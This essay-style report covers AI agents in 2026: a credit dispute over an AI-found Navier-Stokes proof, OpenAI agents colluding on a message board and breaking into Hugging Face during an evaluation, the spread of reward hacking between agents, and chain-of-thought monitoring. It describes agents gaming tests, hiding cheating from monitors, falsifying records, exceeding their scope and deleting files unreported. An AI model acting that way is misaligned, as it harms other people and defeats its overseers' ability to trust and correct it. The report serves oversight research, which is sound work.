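Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve tests, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. These criticisms may be a little harsh on the opening, which describes the vortex and the pulses clearly in about four pages, but they do apply to the more than 100 pages of estimates that follow.

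Terence Tao had warned of such an outcome before OpenAI announced anything. *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (eChai, 2026) summarises a post of 3 September in which Tao described a company solving the problem with enormous computing power and keeping the process private, so that mathematics gained almost nothing.

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, then did much of the explaining. They first wrote a two-part exposition. The second part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), deals with the pulses and corrections. On 27 November, less than twelve weeks after the announcement, they released their simplified proof.

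Lei and Ren keep two of OpenAI's ideas. One is to make five running totals across the vortex match those of the outer flow, so that changes to the profile stay local. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses, in positive amounts, can supply exactly the missing momentum. Lei and Ren replace much of the rest. Their new outer flow makes three stages of the original construction unnecessary, and they use exact formulas in place of one of its infinite sums.

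Lei and Ren also found a neater way to correct the pulses. In OpenAI's proof, each round of corrections leaves an error for the next round to fix. After some initial steps, they instead look for a correction that already accounts for its own side effects. They define a map that turns a trial correction into a better one, and show that the map always brings two trials closer together. Such a map leaves exactly one trial unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads to 2 from any starting point, and 2 stays at 2.

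The new proof is still well over 100 pages long, but it shows which features of the flow matter. Lei and Ren prove that, once the basic geometry is fixed, their estimate for the force depends only on a limited set of bounds on the background flow. The same estimate holds for other flows that meet those bounds, so a reader can predict where the method will work. Lei and Ren also show that an arbitrarily small force is enough if the fluid starts out moving.

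Experts could do this from the finished proof, without the agents' 130 billion tokens, but it took them months that the 88 hours don't include. According to NPR, OpenAI has since set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results, though the group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

### Where the idea came from

The proof also doesn't show who had the idea first. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years developing ways to make fluids blow up with an outside force. They stack infinitely many layers of smooth flow into a "cascade" that becomes singular. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but their force wasn't smooth enough to meet the Millennium Prize conditions.

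Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this programme with help from Claude and Codex. By 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, which they published about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The previous-work section of OpenAI's paper doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, and a proof checker would not detect this omission.

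Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admits. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached the company. He told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence, and that the agents, rather than a person, may have been the ones who knew.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result is a different theorem because it needs no force. OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

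Outside reports don't settle how similar the approaches are. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the approaches "appear to be different". Both descriptions could be right if the proofs each use a smooth force but construct the flow differently. Even a close match would be weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

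The two sides also disagree about their private talks on credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says the discussion was about who could write up OpenAI's proof, and that Alpöge's job at Anthropic was a difficulty there. Bubeck has apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations.

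An idea could have reached the agents in several ways, and each would leave different evidence. If the rumour led staff to favour the forced versions, the dated prompts should show it. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all the prompts. It also says it assigned all four versions, which would count against this explanation if the prompts confirm it. If the agents found something in their stored copy of the internet, their tool logs should show what they opened. TNW says the logs would help to settle the dispute, as would knowing which products the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on their data. Influence through training would be the hardest to trace. A model can use something it learned in training without mentioning the source or being able to identify it, so even complete chains of thought from all 10,000 agents might not settle whether this happened.

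Authors can at least state what they know. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a related paper from Buckmaster's side, names the earlier proof it builds on and reports that Claude helped identify that proof's key elements and reproduce its argument. It credits the authors with many of the simplifications, some inspired by another branch of the field, and says that Claude and Codex wrote the Lean version. Readers must take the authors' word for most of this, but they can compare the new argument with the earlier papers named there.

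## The records of 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and three outsiders then spent six days examining the records. Investigators need such records to work out what happened when agents misbehave. They have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can confirm the Navier–Stokes theorem without anyone reading what the agents wrote while searching for a proof.

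### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security evaluation. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the vulnerability could not lead to the flag.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, found a shared internal service where they could leave messages and used it to pool their attempts to get past the scorer. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran a research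 model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the benchmark's paper, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to defeat the check they expected.

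Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until 20 July.

### Matching messages to transcripts

The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, which is only a guess, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them at the reading speed assumed earlier for the C compiler.

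The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. They used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 a transcript, and searching the transcripts of 30,000 agents at the same rate would cost $9 million. The $400,000 includes much repeated and exploratory work, so a single planned pass should be cheaper.

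The board showed only the names that agents had given themselves, so the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author, but not the action, for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. With one message in 100 unmatched, it shows at the 95% confidence level that these agents wrote at least about 95.3% of the messages.

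An earlier version of this test showed that the first records OpenAI supplied were badly incomplete. They consisted of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

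They also needed to know who had read each message. For each stretch of transcript, an AI analyst listed the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important ones it read and responded to. By matching the two lists, they could trace how a request or idea passed from one agent to another. On 9 July, for example, one agent asked on the board whether anyone had access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The next day, another agent took up the request and found working login details that users had exposed by accident. By 11 July, hundreds of agents had joined in.

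The matching also identified an agent that was organising work for others. While it was active, this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through several intermediaries. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts would see an agent carrying out a request, with no sign of where the request had started.

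The matched lists are less reliable for counting. They contain about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board ever held, probably because they include many that agents tried and failed to post. The order of events is more reliable, even though the transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

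### What the chains of thought revealed

OpenAI said in its first statement, in July, that the models had inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym and had looked for secret information to cheat with. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summed this up at the time as stealing the answers. The agents' actions fit that description, but an agent could download a private dataset of other agents' attempts either to get the answers in it or to learn how the scorer judged those attempts.

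The chains of thought point mostly to the second motive. An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most were interested in both. The scorer was the main reason for around 60 of them, and solutions or other attempts were the main reason for around 30.

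Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as theirs, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But the agents' situation fits the investigators' reading better. The agents could already produce every flag, and many had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned.

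The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping answer keys out of reach would do little to deter agents that are looking for information about how they will be scored.

Overseers could also use the text to explain some runs that would otherwise look like ordinary failures. Several agents risked or gave up their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An overseer who saw only its actions would probably have recorded a crash or a bad submission.

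Overseers also can't tell from an agent's actions whether it knew it was breaking the rules. Many of these agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but usually carried on. One wrote that it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. The agents often wrote about getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

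The search for agents that thought of alerting a human found between three and six, and none of them did. Such a search can miss cases, but even if the analyst missed nine out of ten, only 30 to 60 of the 1,300 agents would have considered it.

Readers outside OpenAI have less evidence to examine. The company limited the published report to thirty raw quotations from chains of thought, so many of the other excerpts are paraphrased.

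### Relying on AI analysts

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often left out what mattered most. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. They say they had to defer substantially to the analysts.

The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One analyst left out a large amount of data from a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed other errors. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found, but no team of people could have covered the material in six days.

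The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make the deception clear. A second analyst who reviewed the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysts were presumably the same model, so they may have resembled the judges in Iyengar's data that shared a blind spot, where extra verdicts did little to catch errors.

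GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also worried that reading so much about agents working together might make it more inclined to side with the agents. A model from another developer might have had different biases, but it would still have needed checking.

Agents had also falsified small parts of some of the records.

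The agreement with OpenAI set further limits. The investigation covered essentially one week and seven questions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

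### Whether anyone could have anticipated it

Agents that failed at the intended method tried a wider range of others. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but that such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents therefore discussed at most about 213 different tasks, including no more than 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

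The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the share that no model has solved. Either that estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions did not exploit the program as intended.

Besides difficulty, time also mattered: the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the board, and OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, in which probing had sometimes earned a reward.

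The number of agents made a rare discovery likely. If one agent has a 0.01% chance of finding such a channel, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is 63%. The real chance per agent must have been higher, because agents set up two separate boards within about five hours on 8 July. Once a board existed, this calculation no longer applied, because other agents only had to come across the first agent's message and could build on what the rest had found.

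OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But it had seen most of the parts before:

- In May, agents in training left one another messages through the same internal service, reached the internet and used Hugging Face login details that other people had exposed. An internal team noticed some of the messages and internet use at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to what followed, which was that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.
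- On 4 July, the agents' activity took the service offline. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day.

None of these accounts mentions anyone who predicted an attack on another company. An overseer who had connected the three episodes could reasonably have expected a new message board, and perhaps an interest in Hugging Face. But OpenAI pieced together much of the May history only after the attack, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize in early July how significant the board was.

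OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But people who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, and a fair test would also count its false alarms. The alert on 27 June had already identified the message board, and the failure then was in deciding how to respond to the alert.

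### How cheating spreads between agents

An overseer who tests agents one at a time may badly misjudge how they behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that measured the difference. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program would always fail that test. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the faulty test and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

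In most experiments some agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs, which usually labelled each one as accepted or rejected. The figures below all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but from several separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
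| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which fits the drop after an audit reversed the label. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

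Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In teams, however, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

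The effect varied by model and did not always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

Cheating spread in a similar way among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical problems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining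 problems.

These results make it plausible that the message board itself changed how OpenAI's agents behaved. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The share rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Cheating also rose sharply in Vaid's experiments after agents saw a method succeed, and the experimenter controlled which agents saw it.

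The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent in the real incident was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the 90% might therefore have done something similar alone, if they had known how. Vaid's experiments can't show how many, because they did not include the research model behind most of the attack.

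Vaid's experiments also involved a much smaller offence. The agents wrote code to satisfy one bad test, usually after the experimenter had planted the first cheat. OpenAI's agents found their own first cheats, organised themselves over several days and attacked another company, often after writing that this was out of scope. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this training probably carried over to unofficial channels. That would help explain why its agents gave up their own tasks for the group, which nothing in Vaid's experiments required.

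The finding about warnings is harder to compare because so few of OpenAI's agents objected to anything. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The agent that objected had itself found the exposed login details, so it was not against the attack as a whole.

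Running the same model on the same tasks with and without a board would directly separate the board's influence from the agents' own tendencies. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and blocked even its own researchers from using it.

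## Monitoring coding agents that cheat their tests

Investigators read the Hugging Face agents' chains of thought after the attack, but a monitor can also read a model's chain of thought during training. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues describe using such a monitor to catch a coding model cheating its tests. When they penalised the model each time the monitor flagged its chain of thought, the model kept cheating but the monitor no longer detected it.

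### How training finds a flaw

The model was in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and it worked as an agent that could view and edit files. In each task, it received a partly written program and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test runs one small piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one.

OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and each update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment, which Zvi Mowshowitz identifies in *The Most Forbidden Technique* as "exit(0)" and "raise SkipTest". In Python, exit(0) ends a program immediately and reports no error, while SkipTest makes the testing software skip a test. The environments evidently treated both as success. In other cases, the agent decompiled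 leftover files that contained the solution, or wrote code that looked up the expected answer in the test file.

Nobody has to show a model such tricks. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common training method in which the model attempts each task several times. If attempt i earns the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = R_i − (average reward of the group).

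The update makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage A_i is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail honestly and one passes by skipping the tests. The average reward is 1/8, so the cheat's advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. On an easier task where four honest attempts also pass, the average reward is 5/8 and the cheat's advantage is 3/8. So the same cheat gets more than twice the reinforcement on the task the model can't yet solve.

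A cheat that is rare at first can still appear many times early in training. Yan and Hewitt's set-up makes 128 attempts per training step. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of cheating, the first 100 steps will contain about 13 cheats on average, and the chance that they contain none is about three in a million. In OpenAI's run, the cheating rate rose sharply with each hack, then fell after staff noticed the hack and patched the flaw.

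### What each monitor caught

The chain-of-thought monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model than the one being trained. It was given a simple prompt and the agent's reasoning, actions and final output. For comparison, an action-only monitor was given just the code changes and commands. The chain-of-thought monitor caught many hacks that the action-only monitor missed, while the reverse almost never happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later studied this advantage more broadly.

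OpenAI's announcement charts the hacks that each monitor caught, but doesn't say how often either flagged honest work. Without that, it is hard to judge how useful the monitors would be elsewhere, especially where cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating runs and 1% of honest ones:

| Share of runs that cheat | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 0.8% | 42% |
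| 0.1% | 8% |

The two spikes were a fairly easy case because cheating was so common that even a monitor with a mediocre false-alarm rate would have been right about most of what it flagged.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the program apparently lacked a component called BuildTool, and the agent added a function that skipped every test with the message "Skipping all tests due to unimplemented BuildTool". Programmers often skip tests for unfinished features, so someone who read only the code could take this for a sensible temporary measure. But the chain of thought begins "To skip all tests" and goes straight to how to do it. It doesn't mention building BuildTool, which was presumably the agent's task.

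The code in this example is only a few lines long, and a careful reviewer might have objected to it without reading the agent's reasoning. OpenAI expects that reasoning to matter more as the agents' work grows. A reviewer could easily miss one bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, but would probably notice a sentence in which the agent says it is planting one.

### Training against the monitor

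OpenAI next trained an agent and lowered its reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. At first, the agent solved more tasks without cheating. With further training, it still cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating.

This is unsurprising given the rewards. For example, a pass might earn 1 and a failure 0, and a flag might subtract 0.5. On a task the agent can't solve, honest work would then earn 0, a flagged cheat 0.5 and an undetected cheat 1. The penalty does favour honesty on tasks the agent can solve, which may be why the early results looked good.

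In OpenAI's example of the hidden cheating, the agent writes at length about why a counter goes up when it shouldn't. Near the end it mentions either changing the program or having the "test adapted to behavior". It then deletes the line that checks the counter and leaves a comment about "adjusting expectation". The agent's diagnosis could be sincere, since a hack this simple needs very little planning.

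In this case, the code is stronger evidence of cheating than the chain of thought. OpenAI let this monitor read only the chain of thought, to isolate the effect of training on it, and a monitor that also saw the code change could well have caught the deletion. The experiment therefore shows that the chain of thought can stop being useful evidence, but not that a monitor with access to everything would have failed.

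When the monitor's alarms stop, a developer can't tell from that alone whether training has produced an agent that rarely hacks its tests or one that does almost nothing else. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found both outcomes in runs that had the same low monitor reading and differed only in their random seed. To tell them apart, a developer needs a separate check, such as tests that weren't used in training.

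### The recommendation and its cost

OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that they shouldn't heavily reward or penalise a model for what it writes there. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, calls the drawbacks of this approach a "monitorability tax". Developers give up the early improvement in honest work that such pressure can bring. They can't safely train the chain of thought to be fit for users to read, though a second model can summarise it for users. They may also have to pay for longer reasoning, because training a model to be brief puts pressure on the same text.

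Even a company that accepts the drawbacks of leaving chains of thought ungraded can grade them by mistake. OpenAI later discovered that it had done this in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Pressure can also be indirect. Suppose training environments have ten flaws, the monitor reveals cheating on eight, and staff patch those. Any cheating that training still rewards then uses the two flaws the monitor can't help staff find. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's researchers raising this possibility and saying they had no evidence of it so far. I think it is a real concern but a poor reason to leave known flaws unpatched, since those would keep rewarding cheating too.

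Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agrees with the recommendation but warns against treating it as a cure-all. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its plans out of the text even without being trained to.

### Search in training and search within a run

A coding agent's cheating can come from two kinds of search. During training, the agent tries many behaviours over many episodes, each a single attempt at a task. Within a single run, it may also try one fix after another until the tests pass.

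The search within a run usually leaves a readable transcript of each change, each test result and often a stated reason for the next change. An overseer can see, for example, that the agent tried three legitimate fixes before it edited the test. The stated reasons may be wrong or incomplete, but the transcript still records the order of events.

Training leaves a less useful record. A developer can store every attempt, but each of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs involved about 100,000 of them. A behaviour becomes common because of the pattern of rewards across all the attempts, so no single attempt explains it. The finished model retains a tendency to cheat, and can do so on its first try without searching.

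Yan and Hewitt tested whether the model's text would reveal such a tendency. They trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instruction, and never penalised the chain of thought. The prompts didn't mention the reward. They also trained control models with the correct reward.

| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward favoured | Hacking rate | Rate in control models |
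|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Judging | Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 93–100% | 0% |
| Coding | Pass every test | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 59–67% | 11–15% |

A monitor that read the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the hacking runs on average. In the writing task, models reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much.

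Some of this is due to the experiment's design. The monitor saw the question and the reasoning but not the answer, and counting the answer's words would have exposed the first hack. The coding reward is also strange, because the model earned it only if its program failed a test, whereas with a real flawed test suite any program that passes earns the reward.

OpenAI's model was also learning from a flawed check, yet before the penalty it often wrote thoughts as blunt as "Let's hack". The most likely reason for the difference is that its hacks required planning. The agent had been told to make the tests pass and had to decide which file to change and what would make the tests stop, so its reasoning dealt with those decisions. A model can learn to write too much, or to prefer one developer's answers, without any plan. If this explanation is right, a monitor will be better at catching elaborate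 cheats than simple habits.

Yan and Hewitt also put some of the training search into words. They gave a language model examples of attempts with high and low rewards, had it infer what the reward favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. This raised their two measures of monitorability by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. One coding model now wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The method didn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance, but it depended on the language model spotting the pattern.

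*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) likewise reports that extra training helped a monitor catch more of the coding hacks by a model that had learned to obscure them. The improvement remained when the comparison covered only prompts on which the model had hacked both before and after the extra training. In one setting, however, the monitor still caught only about 43% of the programs that gave special treatment to known test inputs.

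### Monitors in use in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs.

That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would produce at least 100,000 false alarms on the same work, so this monitor must be far more selective. The alert count doesn't show how much the monitor misses. Tarre (2026), in the Australian edition's report, adds that a test exercise was easier for the monitor than real use, and that agents mostly bent rules to finish their tasks. The monitor reads a session only after it ends, so it can't stop the agent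 partway through.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar monitor to look for cheating in its security evaluations, where agents have to find a hidden string without breaking the rules. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the institute's July results for five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The top two differ by only seven runs, too few to rank them.

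AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such figures as lower bounds. The institute repeatedly adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and used cases people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. NIST similarly warns that its review tool may have missed some cheating in past agent evaluations, although people confirmed every case NIST reported.

In AISI's tests, reading the chain of thought alone did not reveal every case of cheating. When the reasoning did mention the rules, it did not reliably show what the agent would do next. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Asking the agents afterwards could not replace a monitor, because they said their cheating was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every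 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A monitor also needs an intact record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found no case among its incidents where an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident it collected. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents falsified small parts of some records.

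### How often current agents cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

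The test also covers misbehavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating on one or two of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the rest would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that cheated every time on one scenario and almost never elsewhere would score about 4.1%. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job should therefore look at the results for similar scenarios, which Gray Swan also publishes. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so its cheating isn't confined to a few unusual tasks.

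The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because each variant ran only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between a few per cent and more than half is far too large to be due to chance.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% a run, a search of 100 independent runs would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. A scaffold that keeps the best-scoring result might then select a cheating result, as happened with Sakana's kernels.

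The rates may not carry over to other conditions. Whether agents cheat depends on their instructions as well as on their teammates' cheating. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

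User reports suggest that a test for reward hacking would miss many of the problems people have with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 1,566 of them as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, with some complaints in several categories. Nobody has verified these reports, and the count for test tampering may be low partly because people are much more likely to notice a deleted file than a test that passes for the wrong reason.

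## What chain-of-thought monitors see when reasoning is short or records are long

A chain-of-thought monitor can only flag what a model writes down. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons a model might write down what an overseer needs. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may tend to think out loud. They trust the second reason less because future training could easily override that tendency.

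Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can't return to a lower one unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back in, so long reasoning has to use the text as working memory. The text may still not reveal misbehaviour, because the model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need very little reasoning.

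Search could make a hard task less dependent on written reasoning. Suppose an agent has to make a slow program with 500 possible configurations meet a speed target. If the agent reasons through the problem, it might write that a safety check takes up most of the running time and that it will switch the check off. A monitor could flag that sentence. But the agent could instead write "try every configuration", run a script and submit the first one that passes. If that configuration switches off the safety check, the chain of thought is honest and complete but gives the monitor nothing to flag, because the agent never considered the check.

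The argument about working memory still applies to the second agent, but its memory is a file of test results that it reads back in. A monitor would have to find the problem in the actions and the final program.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour. They are of three types:

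- **Intervention:** the experimenters change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to detect whether this influenced the answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to say which path the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model hacked its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

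The summary score is called g-mean². In its simplest form, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

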